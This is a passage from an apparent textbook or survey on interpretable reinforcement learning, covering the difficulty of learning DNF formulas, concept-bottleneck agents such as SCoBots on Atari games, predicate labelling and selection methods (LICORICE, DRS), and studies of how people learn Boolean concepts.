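| DNF with k terms | Examples | n<sup>O(k)</sup> |
| Decision tree with s leaves | Examples | n<sup>O(log s)</sup> |
| DNF with polynomially many terms | Examples, all screens equally likely | n<sup>O(log(n/ε))</sup> |
| DNF with s terms, no negations | Examples and queries | Polynomial in n and s |
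| DNF with k terms | Examples and queries | Polynomial in n and 2<sup>k</sup> |

The approach in the fourth row works because the learner can ignore long terms when all screens are equally likely. A term with 30 literals, for example, is then true in about one screen in a billion. In real games, screens are not equally likely, so a 30-literal term that describes a common object may be true much of the time.

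Queries help most when the formula has additional structure. *On Learning Read-k-Satisfy-j DNF* (Aizenstein, Blum and colleagues, 1995) lists several classes of formulas with such structure, including those in which each variable occurs at most twice. The paper's own algorithm allows more occurrences if only a few terms can be true at the same time. Without such a restriction, learning formulas with three occurrences per variable is already as hard as learning DNFs in general.

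Recent progress has mostly helped learners that can make queries. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) presents an algorithm for DNFs whose terms all have the same, or nearly the same, length. It runs in quasi-polynomial time (slightly more than polynomial), whereas the best earlier methods took time exponential in the number of terms or in n<sup>1/3</sup>. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) improves on the query algorithms in the last row of the table, but describes progress on the problem as quite limited. Neither result makes it practical to learn a DNF from labelled screens alone.

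### Whether neural networks escape these limits

Neural networks routinely learn from raw pixels, which raises the question of whether these limits matter in practice. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) tested networks on sparse parity, one of the hardest simple cases. All inputs are random, and the label is 1 if an odd number of k particular inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The other inputs are irrelevant. For k = 3, this is a 3-DNF with four terms.

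Parities are hard to learn because a partly correct guess gives no feedback. A learner that has found two of the three relevant pixels still predicts no better than chance. Few examples are needed, since 41 random screens with correct labels would rule out every wrong set of three pixels with a probability of more than 97%. Without noise, the parity is also easy to find, because each example gives a linear equation and standard algebra solves the system. But a small share of wrong labels breaks this method, and researchers believe that the time needed to find k relevant pixels among n then has to grow as n to a power proportional to k. For gradient descent with a constant level of noise, this is a proven lower bound for any network architecture.

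Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on 10, 20 or 30 inputs, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. They varied the starting weights, the loss function and the number of examples per step. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. So networks can learn these functions even though the training setup doesn't specify that only a few inputs matter. A simplified transformer also succeeded, but only with at least 16 examples per step.

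In most runs, the error stayed close to 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues show that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant inputs from the start, and that training gradually amplifies this difference long before the error begins to fall. The timing also doesn't fit a random search, which would sometimes succeed almost immediately. In a million runs, none finished much earlier than usual.

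However, the number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, close to the lower bound, and the power increased for larger n. If the number of steps grows as n<sup>3</sup> for k = 3, going from 30 inputs to the screen's 7,056 multiplies it by 13 million, so a run that took 1,000 steps would take 13 billion. The paper also proves that some two-layer networks need few steps, but each step then uses a batch of up to n<sup>O(k)</sup> examples, so the saving in steps is offset by the number of examples.

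Networks that play games succeed because the useful concepts on a screen are rarely parities of pixels. When a ball appears, many neighbouring pixels change together, and each gives some information about the ball. Gradient descent can start from these weak signals and improve step by step. Barak and colleagues also cite work in which networks learn parities efficiently when the inputs have a favourable structure rather than being uniformly random. A network also doesn't have to return a formula, so the results on short DNFs don't apply to it.

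Intermediate concepts also reduce the amount of searching. If a learner of the three-pixel parity is given a predicate for "exactly one of the first two pixels is on", it only has to find one more pixel. It then tries about 7,000 pairs of that predicate and a pixel instead of 59 billion sets of three pixels. Valiant's advice to teach complicated concepts through simpler ones would help a network here as much as a learner of formulas.

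### What a formula over pixels describes

Even if none of these problems arose and a learner returned a perfectly accurate formula over pixels, a reader would have trouble using it.

If a ball appears as a solid block of four by four pixels, the conjunction of those 16 pixels is true when the ball is in one position. If the ball moves one pixel to the right, the leftmost column of those pixels turns off and the conjunction becomes false. The conjunction is also true when a wall covers the same area, so the formula needs up to 20 more literals to require that the surrounding pixels are off.

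The ball can be in 81 × 81 = 6,561 places. A formula for "there is a ball on the screen" therefore has 6,561 terms, with more than 100,000 literals even without the surrounding pixels. The terms share no structure that the learner can use, so seeing the ball in one place doesn't help it recognise the ball in another. A condition involving a ball and a paddle needs a term for each combination of their positions. If the game changes the background colour at night, the pixels may switch between on and off, which would make the whole formula fail.

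The word "ball" doesn't appear in this formula. A reader could draw each term's pixels on a grid and recognise the shape, but that step isn't in the formula. Shortening the formula doesn't help either. If a ball always enters the screen at the same point, a learner may find that one pixel predicts it perfectly. The formula is then the single condition "pixel 3,412 is on", but a reader can't tell what it detects or whether it would still work on another level.

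### Pairs of screen elements in Atari games

Before neural networks became the dominant approach, researchers tried to bridge this gap with hand-designed features. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a standard platform for testing agents on Atari 2600 games and reported results for several sets of yes/no features. The agents used a version of Sarsa to learn a weighted sum of these features.

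The simplest set, called Basic, divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and has one feature for each tile and each of 128 colours, which makes 28,672. For example, one feature is true when there is red anywhere in a particular tile. This is easier to interpret than a single pixel, and it stays true if a red object moves a little within the tile. A second set, BASS, adds pairwise combinations of such features. Pairing all the Basic features would give 411 million combinations, so BASS uses only eight colours. A third set uses the console's memory instead of the screen. It has a feature for each bit and one for the AND of every pair of bits. With 1,024 bits, this makes 524,800 features, none of which means anything to a person who doesn't know how the game uses its memory.

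Pairs of tiles still depend on absolute position. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced them with relative offsets. Each such feature is true if, anywhere on the screen, one colour appears at a certain distance and direction from another. The same feature can detect that a ball is just above a paddle wherever the two are.

On the 7,056-pixel screen, the feature "two pixels are on, one of them five places to the right of the other" replaces a 2-DNF with 6,636 terms, one for each possible position. There are 24.9 million pairs of pixels but only 13,944 different offsets. This reduction relies on the designer's knowledge that position usually doesn't matter, and a learner that treats pixels as unrelated predicates can't use that knowledge.

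The first set of offset features, B-PROS, beat an earlier hand-designed set in most games with half as many training episodes, though the two evaluations differed slightly. Later sets also compare successive frames to capture movement. The last set, Blob-PROST, groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into blobs and compares the blobs' positions. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it has 114,702,400 possible features. A separate weight for each feature and each of the console's 18 actions would require over two billion weights. Most of these features never occur, because a screen contains few blobs and each game shows only some of the possible combinations. Learning with them therefore takes much less computation than training a deep Q-network.

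By then, deep Q-networks had already reached human-level scores in most of the games. Researchers designed Blob-PROST to find out which properties of the network explained its success, and concluded that their fixed features were about as good as the ones it had learned. Neural networks nevertheless became the standard approach, since they don't need a designer to choose features. The kind normally used for images applies the same small filters at every position, so it can also detect an object wherever it appears. But its features have no names, while a Blob-PROST feature at least specifies two colours and an offset, which a person who knows the game can often translate into "the ball is above the paddle".

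## Getting predicates from images and choosing among them

An agent that sees only images can still use readable conditions if it first translates each image into predicates. Usually, a neural network turns the pixels into a short list of named predicates, such as "lava ahead", and a second part chooses the action from that list alone. Individual pixels mean nothing to a reader, but only the network handles them, so people only need to read the second part.

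Researchers call such a model a concept bottleneck, because everything the agent knows about the image has to pass through the named predicates. In symbols,

$$a = f(g(x)), \qquad g(x) \in \{0,1\}^k$$

where x is the image, g predicts k predicates, and f chooses the action a. If f is a formula, learning it becomes manageable again. With 11 predicates, there are 242 terms of at most two literals, compared with 99.6 million for a screen of 7,056 pixels.

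A bottleneck also lets people correct the agent while it runs. Suppose the toy agent's network fails to detect the lava ahead and outputs L = 0. Someone who notices can set L to 1, and the agent will turn left if the left cell is free, without retraining. Two papers on teams of agents use this property. In *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, changing an agent's predicates was a reliable way to tell whether the agents had learned to coordinate. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an expert defines the predicates. Training became more stable and needed less experience, and correcting wrong predictions recovered part of the performance lost in moving from simulation to reality.

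The predicates still need a meaning, which a designer can define through objects and their positions or through thresholds on quantities such as speed. Alternatively, people or another model can label example images, and the network learns to predict those labels.

### Finding objects and comparing them

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from objects. Their agents, called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), play Atari games in three steps:

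1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as class, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. A relation extractor applies a fixed set of functions to these objects. They include the distance between two objects along each axis, the speed of an object, and the point on one object's path that lies closest to another.
3. An action selector chooses the action from the properties and relations.

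As an invented example from Pong, suppose the ball is at height 100 and the agent's paddle is at height 112, measured in pixels down from the top of the screen. The relation extractor computes that the ball is 12 pixels above the paddle. If the action selector contains the test "the ball is more than 5 pixels above the paddle", the test is true and the agent moves up.

The action selector starts as a small neural network that learns from reward with PPO. VIPER, the imitation method, then copies this network into a decision tree. Each test in the tree compares one number with a threshold, so each test is a predicate, and the paths that lead to the same action form a DNF. In the skiing game, for example, one SCoBot turns right when the left flag of the next gate is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

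The relations matter because a tree can only compare a number with a fixed threshold. "The ball is above the paddle" compares two changing numbers, so a tree without relations would have to approximate it with many thresholds. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games. Agents that still chose actions with the neural network did noticeably worse in only one, since a network can compute the differences itself.

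A person can guide a SCoBot by removing objects, properties, relations or actions that seem irrelevant, or by using the relations to define extra rewards.

### Scores in nine games

The table shows average scores after training on 20 million frames, with three training runs for each kind of agent. The deep agent is an ordinary network that receives images.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Deep agent | Random | Human |
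|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
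| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents in every game and slightly better in five, including Boxing, but in Boxing this is true only of the unguided version. The guided version scored 69.0, well below the deep agent's 90.3. Its designers had removed the objects' previous positions and all measures of speed, which probably help in Boxing. Pruning predicates by hand can evidently remove useful ones.

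SCoBots had an important advantage in the comparison because a program called OCAtari found the objects for them, reading the console's memory almost without error, while the deep agents had to learn from pixels. The deep agents were also not particularly strong. On an older version of the games, deep agents trained in the same project scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The newer version is harder because it repeats the agent's last action a quarter of the time, and the paper has no SCoBot scores for the older one.

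To test the effect of imperfect object extraction, Delfosse and colleagues made the extractor miss 5% of objects and added random errors of about three pixels to the positions. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. However, this test used the neural action selector, and a tree with sharp thresholds may react more strongly to a three-pixel error.

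Extra rewards explain the large gains in Skiing and Kangaroo. Skiing rewards the player for passing gates only at the end of the run, so the agent can't easily tell which moves helped. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the distance to the two flags of the next gate, and the agent learned to stop between the flags. When they also rewarded speed, it skied down the slope and came close to the human score. In Kangaroo, the aim is to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. A reward for moving towards the baby led the guided agents to complete the level, while the deep agents never did. Writing that reward required knowing the level, since the right direction alternates from one floor to the next.

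### What the Pong agent was watching

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, so a good player should watch the ball. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot and found that it chose its moves mainly by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal. A learner could not have learned from rewards in the original game that the ball was the better thing to watch, just as no example from the toy grid distinguishes L AND F from L AND F AND NOT W.

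To check this reading of the tree, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. SCoBots trained on the original game fell to the level of random play, and so did the deep agents. Hiding the paddle makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could itself hurt an agent, so they also used a variant in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

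The deep agents' failure is especially informative because there was no sign of it in their importance maps, a common type of explanation. These maps highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's decision. They marked the ball and both paddles, as we would expect if the agents were playing sensibly. But a map shows only which parts of the image matter, while a test such as "the opponent's paddle is more than 5 pixels above mine" also shows how the agent uses them.

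Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training new agents, which played well with and without a visible opponent. Getting the same effect with an ordinary deep agent would have required changing the training images or the game itself.

### Learning the objects from images

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the objects read from the console's memory with objects that a network called SPACE finds in game images. SPACE learns to reconstruct the images from separate foreground objects and a background, so nobody has to label where the objects are. Two additional training signals improve the results. One uses motion to locate objects, and the other pushes the network to describe the same object similarly in successive frames.

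A clustering algorithm then groups the descriptions into classes, and a tracker links each object to its earlier position so that the relation extractor can calculate its speed. The clusters have no names, so someone has to label each one, for example as "ball" or "paddle", before a reader can use it.

For the final step, Grandien and colleagues trained a neural network on the relations and used ECLAIRE to turn the network into rules. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, choose this action", and the rules that apply in a state vote on the action. To understand a decision, a reader therefore has to look at all the rules that voted.

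The next table gives average rewards in each game for the configuration in which the complete system did best. This configuration used hand-pruned relations in Pong and no pruning in Boxing. The highest possible reward in Pong is 21.

| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, true objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Neural network, learned objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
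| Rules, learned objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Deep agent on images | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Pong, the complete system performs nearly as well as the deep agent. In Boxing, the neural network scored 28 points lower with learned objects than with true ones, and converting it into rules lowered the score by another 13. With true objects, the conversion lowered the score by less than 2 points. Poor objects can therefore also make the next step less reliable. Grandien and colleagues describe this accumulation of errors as a possible drawback of building an agent from separate parts.

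The best configuration's result is also fragile. Without pruning, the network with learned objects still scored 16.8 in Pong, but the rules extracted from it scored −7.6. Each figure is an average over only five episodes. In Skiing, the extractor identified about four in five objects correctly and mistook many trees for the player. Grandien and colleagues did not train an agent on that game because its delayed rewards require additional techniques.

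A list of objects also leaves out some of what a player needs to know. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent has to find its way through a maze, but the objects and the distances between them don't describe the corridors. Delfosse and colleagues name this as a limitation of their approach.

### Learning predicates from labelled states

If the useful predicates are not simple functions of object positions, a network can learn them from labelled images. Training then needs labels to correct the network's predicates as well as rewards to improve the agent's actions. The labels take more work to provide. If an agent trains on 20 million frames and each frame takes five seconds to label, labelling them all would take one person more than three years.

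*LICORICE* (2024), by Ye, Milani, Gordon and Fang, describes a training method that asks for far fewer labels. It combines three measures:

- **Alternating between labelling and training.** The agent collects states, gets labels for some of them, improves its predicates and its policy, and repeats the cycle. An agent that can't yet open doors never sees the next room, so labels from the start of training would leave that room out.
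- **Spreading the sample out.** The method keeps only some of the states the agent passes through, since consecutive frames are almost identical.
- **Asking where predictors disagree.** Several networks learn the predicates from the labels so far. If all five say that a door is open, another label would probably add little. If three say "open" and two say "closed", the state is worth labelling.

This is the same principle as labelling the states on which the formulas in a version space differ.

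With these measures, agents needed at most 500 labels in three environments and at most 5,000 in two harder ones, with no reported loss in performance. At five seconds each, 5,000 labels take about seven hours. However, the labels came from the environment's own program. Human annotators would make mistakes and might disagree about vague predicates such as "the ball is close".

The experiments also used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, as an annotator. It takes an image and a question in ordinary language, such as whether the agent carries a key, and returns an answer. Its labels were good enough in some environments but not in others, and its error varied by predicate. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would do. But they suggest checking each predicate separately, because an average over all predicates can hide one that the model almost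 always gets wrong.

This check is necessary even when the agent earns a high reward. *LICORICE* uses separate losses for the policy and the predicates, so a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. An agent could play well with predicates that are often wrong, perhaps because it needs only a few of them or has learned to use the wrong values consistently. In either case, a reader who assumed the predicates were accurate would misunderstand the agent.

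Another approach is to first train a strong agent without a bottleneck and then teach a concept-based model to imitate it. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) do this in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*. Training one policy to copy another is usually called "policy distillation". The trained agent supplies an action for every state, so the imitating model doesn't have to discover good behaviour through trial and error. However, the imitating model still needs predicates, and it can only copy decisions that those predicates can distinguish.

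### How errors in the predicates add up

Suppose an agent uses five predicates, each of which is right in 95% of states, and the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

so the agent has at least one wrong predicate in almost a quarter of all states. The problem grows with the number of predicates:

| Number of predicates | All right, if each is 95% accurate | All right, if each is 99% accurate |
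|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 11 | 57% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 57 | 5% | 56% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If the network loses track of the ball, every predicate about the ball may be wrong at once. If five predicates are each 95% accurate, the chance that all are right can range from 75%, if no two errors coincide, to 95%, if they always do.

A wrong predicate also doesn't always change the action. Suppose each of the three predicates in the toy condition (L AND F) OR (W AND F) is 95% accurate, with independent errors. When the cell ahead is clear and the left cell is blocked, the formula is right 99.5% of the time, because at least two predicates have to be wrong to make it true. Its accuracy is lowest, at 90.5%, when there is lava ahead and the left cell is free, which is when the agent most needs to turn. In that case, an error in L or F is usually enough to make the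 formula false.

As with the formulas for single neurons, accuracy is a poor measure for predicates that are rarely true. Suppose there is lava ahead in 5% of states, and a network is wrong 5% of the time whether or not lava is present. The network is 95% accurate and detects most of the lava, but half of its warnings are false. Designers should measure missed cases and false alarms separately for each predicate.

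Errors in the predicates harm the elimination method just as wrong labels do, so CN2 or the column-generation learner is a better choice. Learning the condition from the network's predictions instead of the true values also makes sense, because the agent will have only the predictions when it acts. A formula learned this way can favour predicates that the network gets right.

### Which predicates are worth keeping

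A designer wants few predicates, because errors accumulate and readers can follow only so many tests. Choosing them by hand usually means picking a set, training an agent, looking at its score and trying again. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate this choice in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), selects at most k predicates from a bank of candidates.

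The idea is that a predicate is worth keeping if the agent would otherwise confuse states that call for different actions. Raman and colleagues illustrate this with four states in a loop. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns the reward of the state it is in:

| State | Reward | Best action | Even? | Divisible by 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Move | 1 | 0 |
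| 3 | 1 | Stay | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | Move | 1 | 0 |

If the agent may use only one predicate, "even" is the right choice. It stays in odd states and moves in even ones, which is the best possible policy, for an average total reward of 9.5. With "divisible by 3", the agent can't distinguish states 1, 2 and 4, so it has to take the same action in all three. Its best option is to keep moving until it reaches state 3 and then stay there, even if it starts in state 1 and could have stayed at once. The average falls to 9.1. (Both figures fit a discount factor of 0.9 and equally likely starting states.)

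To measure how much a set of predicates confuses, DRS uses the action values Q(s, a) under a good policy. The distance between two states is the largest difference for any action:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

The abstraction error ε is the largest distance between any two states that have the same values for all the selected predicates. With "even", states 1 and 3 look alike, as do states 2 and 4. Each pair has identical action values, so ε = 0. With "divisible by 3", states 1 and 2 look alike. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so ε = 1.9.

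### What the error bound is worth

A theorem from earlier work on state abstraction limits how much reward the agent can lose by using only the selected predicates:

$$V^{*}(s) - V^{c}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

V* is the value of the best policy, and V<sup>c</sup> is the value of the best policy that uses only the selected predicates. If ε is 0, the agent loses nothing. Otherwise, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. With "divisible by 3", it allows a loss of 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, but the real loss is at most 0.9, and no policy in this world can earn more than 10.

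At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the bound is 20,000ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005. States that look alike would then have to agree in the value of every action to within 1/20,000 of that maximum. Raman and colleagues note that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is standard for this kind of result and hard to improve. The bound gives a reason to prefer a small ε, but it doesn't predict how well the agent will perform.

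### Selection as an optimisation problem

DRS has to consider sets of predicates, and 11 out of 44 candidates already allow 7.7 billion sets. Raman and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard in general. They write the choice as a problem that standard solvers can handle:

$$\min \sum_{s,s'} D_{s,s'}(1 - Y_{s,s'})$$

subject to

$$\sum_j x_j \le k, \qquad Y_{s,s'} \le \sum_j x_j \,\mathbf{1}[c_j(s) \ne c_j(s')], \qquad x_j, Y_{s,s'} \in \{0,1\}$$

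Here x<sub>j</sub> is 1 if DRS selects predicate c<sub>j</sub>. Y<sub>s,s′</sub> can be 1 only if at least one selected predicate has different values in the two states. Every pair that the selected predicates don't distinguish adds its distance to the sum. In the four-state example with k = 1, selecting "even" gives a sum of 0. Selecting "divisible by 3" gives 3.8 if each pair counts once, from the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 4). Another constraint requires the selected predicates to distinguish at least a share ρ of the pairs with different best actions. In the experiments, ρ was 0.75 wherever a solution existed.

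DRS evaluates whole sets of predicates, so it can find predicates that matter only in combination, which the G algorithm and iFDD+ can miss. Suppose the best action depends on whether exactly one of A and B holds. Together, A and B distinguish every pair of states that needs different actions, and no other pair of predicates does so unless it carries the same information.

The full problem also requires the solution to separate the most distant pairs first. Raman and colleagues prove that, with this ordering constraint and ρ = 0, DRS finds the set with the smallest abstraction error. They dropped the constraint in their experiments because it was too strict and led to worse results in CartPole, so the theorem does not apply to the version they tested. Without the constraint, DRS minimises a sum of distances instead of the largest distance. It would confuse one pair of states at a distance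 of 5 rather than ten pairs at a distance of 1, although the first choice has the larger ε.

DRS also needs the Q-values to select predicates, so someone has to train an ordinary agent first. This agent doesn't have to be very good. In MiniGrid, a grid world, DRS chose equally effective predicates with an agent that had trained for only 100,000 steps. Selection took less than ten minutes in every environment, since agents encounter few of the possible combinations. In Pong, 228 candidates produced only 1,951 different combinations in 200,000 steps.

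A variant called DRS-log takes prediction errors into account. If two states differ in one selected predicate with accuracy δ, the predictions for them also differ with probability

$$\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2$$

which is 0.905 for δ = 0.95. If they differ in two such predicates, the probability that at least one prediction differs rises to 0.991. DRS-log therefore has a reason to include a second predicate that separates the same important states. The formula is slightly too generous, because it also counts the cases where both predictions are wrong. The agent then sees a difference between the states but takes each for the other.

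### Results by environment

Raman and colleagues tested DRS in CartPole, Pong, Boxing, MiniGrid and Glucose. In MiniGrid the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and in Glucose it chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. Each candidate predicate was either a threshold on a measured quantity or a yes/no fact, such as whether the door is open. CartPole, for example, has four measurements and 12 thresholds, which divide its states into 225 combinations. With three predicates, the agent can distinguish at most eight groups of these combinations.

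DRS selected a quarter of the candidates in each environment. The baselines chose predicates at random, chose those that vary most between states, or added them one at a time according to how well each explains the Q-values. The table shows DRS's lead over the best baseline. In the last column, the agents had weaker predictors, and a random half of the predicates were corrected during the test.

| Environment | Lead with true predicates | With predicted ones | After correcting half |
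|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | At least 58% ahead | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 28% | Best or close to it | 87% |
| Boxing | 5% | Best or close to it | 0.5% |
| Pong | None | Best or close to it | 4% |
| Glucose | 44% | Not tested | Not tested |

(For Glucose, an appendix gives a lead of 131%, apparently with the same number of predicates.)

The large percentages can be misleading because some of the agents performed poorly. On a scale from 0 to 100, the CartPole agents scored no more than 38 with two predicates, however accurate, and no more than 43 with predicates that were 85% accurate. They scored 77 with three predicates at 95% accuracy. That accuracy was enough for a score of 93 in MiniGrid but not for good performance in Pong or Glucose, so a designer can't set one accuracy target for all tasks.

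In Pong, DRS did poorly with true predicates but well with predicted ones. Raman and colleagues suggest that its selection method handles uncertainty better. Another possible reason is that the prediction network gives the agent a graded score for each predicate instead of a yes or no. The score for "the ball is above the middle" may be higher when the ball is far above it, which would tell the agent more than the true predicate does. This would help the agent play, but the predicates would then describe less completely what information the agent uses. To run a Boolean formula on these predictions, one has to round the scores first and check whether the agent still performs well.

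DRS chose sensible predicates in MiniGrid. On average, it kept three of the four predicates for the direction the agent faces, which is enough because if all three are false, the agent must be facing the fourth direction. It also kept the predicate for whether the door is open. The baselines that ranked predicates by variation or by Q-values kept none of the direction predicates.

The prediction networks learned from 50,000 labelled steps, ten times the largest budget in *LICORICE*. These labels also came from the simulator. For a new task without simulator labels, someone would have to combine the two methods. Selecting predicates first avoids labelling ones the agent will never use, but DRS needs the values of all candidates in the sampled states to make its selection. A reasonable compromise would be to label a small sample for all candidates, select predicates, and then label more states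 for only the chosen ones.

### Where the candidates come from

DRS can only select predicates that are already in the bank. If the bank has no test for whether the door is open, ε will show only that some important states still look alike. A designer can then compare two states the agent confuses and look for what distinguishes them.

Language models can reduce the work of filling the bank by proposing predicates in ordinary language from a description of the task. A vision-language model can then label whether each predicate holds in an image. Raman and colleagues cite several papers that use language models to propose or select concepts for image classification, and their method allows for banks of this kind, though their own experiments used hand-made ones. Proposed predicates are likely to overlap and to include some that sound relevant but don't affect the best action, so selection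 becomes more important as candidates become easier to generate.

A test on bird photographs allows a rough comparison between automatic and human selection. The dataset has 312 candidate attributes, and most earlier work used the same 112, which people had selected. When DRS had to choose 112, it picked exactly the same ones, and with 80 its accuracy stayed within 0.6% of the manual selection. Choosing the attributes that vary most also reproduced the manual list, so this simpler rule was as good as DRS for recognising birds. In MiniGrid, however, the same rule missed the direction the agent faces.

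## Checking that a condition is readable and true

A short formula over well-chosen predicates can still mislead. People may misread it, or it may predict the agent's behaviour well on recorded episodes but fail when used to choose actions. A predicate called "lava ahead" may detect the colour orange instead, and a different formula may fit the same data equally well. Each of these four problems needs its own check, because a formula can have one without the others.

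### Which concepts people find hard to learn

The best-known evidence comes from a 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, who had people sort eight objects into two categories of four. The objects differed in three yes/no features, such as shape, colour and size. *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains that there are 70 ways to divide the objects like this, but only six differ in structure. The rest are versions of these six with features or values swapped.

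The original study had only six subjects. In *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (1994), Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated it with 120 students, each of whom learned two of the six types. A computer showed one object at a time, the student chose a category, and the computer gave the right answer. Training ended after 32 consecutive trials without a mistake, or after 400 trials in total.

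The table translates the six types into conditions over the toy agent's predicates L (lava ahead), F (left cell free) and K (carries the key). The errors look low because they are averages over 400 trials and count a student as making no errors after she finished.

| Type | Example | Length in Feldman's count | Corrected length | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | L | 1 | 1 | 1.0% |
| II | L and F are both true or both false | 4 | 4 | 3.2% |
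| III | If F then L, otherwise K | 6 | 4 | 6.1% |
| IV | At least two of L, F and K | 6 | 5 | 6.5% |
| V | Either L or (F AND K), but not both | 6 | 6 | 7.5% |
| VI | An odd number of L, F and K | 10 | 10 | 14.3% |

The order of difficulty matched the one from 1961. Type I was the easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III to V, which did not differ significantly, and finally Type VI.

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that the difficulty of a concept depends on the length of its shortest formula, counted in literals. The formula may be nested, so F AND (L OR W) has length 3. Feldman tested this with 215 people on 41 types of concept, each with three or four features. Participants saw all the examples and non-examples of an invented species of amoeba on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each amoeba from memory.

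Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. People also did better when the smaller set of amoebas was labelled as the examples. This second effect could explain why people find AND easier than OR, which Bruner and his co-authors had noted. The formulas A AND B and A OR B each have two literals, but A AND B is true in one of four cases, while A OR B is true in three. Together, formula length and which set was labelled as the examples explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

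The match with the six types is weaker than it first seemed, because some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found shorter ones and showed that their lengths do not predict the right order of difficulty. The table uses the corrected lengths from *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013). Types II and III both have length 4, yet the students made almost twice as many errors on Type III. The lengths also depend on which connectives a formula may use. If "exactly one of" is allowed, Type VI needs only three literals, but it is still the hardest type to learn.

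Goodwin and Johnson-Laird argue that a concept's difficulty depends on how many separate cases a person has to keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features. This number, which is close to the number of conjunctions in a short DNF, explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's data, although it too gives Types II and III the same value. Anyone limiting a formula's size therefore has a reason to count conjunctions as well as literals.

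Difficulty also depends on the people and the objects. In *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, 228 people learned one type each online. They took almost twice as long as Nosofsky's students on nearly every type, and their error rates on Type II were close to those on Types III to V. Higher pay made no difference. *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning* (Kurtz, 2005) found that Type II is no longer easier than Type IV when the objects are harder to break into features. The length of a formula is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty if readers can't easily tell its predicates apart.

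### Reading a formula instead of learning it

These participants had to discover the concept from examples and remember it, without ever reading a formula, whereas someone who inspects an agent has the condition in front of her. A concept that is hard to discover can be easy to apply once it is worded clearly. For example, "an odd number of L, F and K" is a short phrase, but writing it with AND, OR and NOT takes ten literals.

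People rarely describe concepts with minimal formulas. In an experiment by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, participants learned how the positions of three switches controlled a light. Only 2% of their descriptions were minimal Boolean formulas. Participants often used counting or comparison instead, saying for example that two switches had to be in the same position. Translating a learned formula into such language may help readers more than removing another literal from it.

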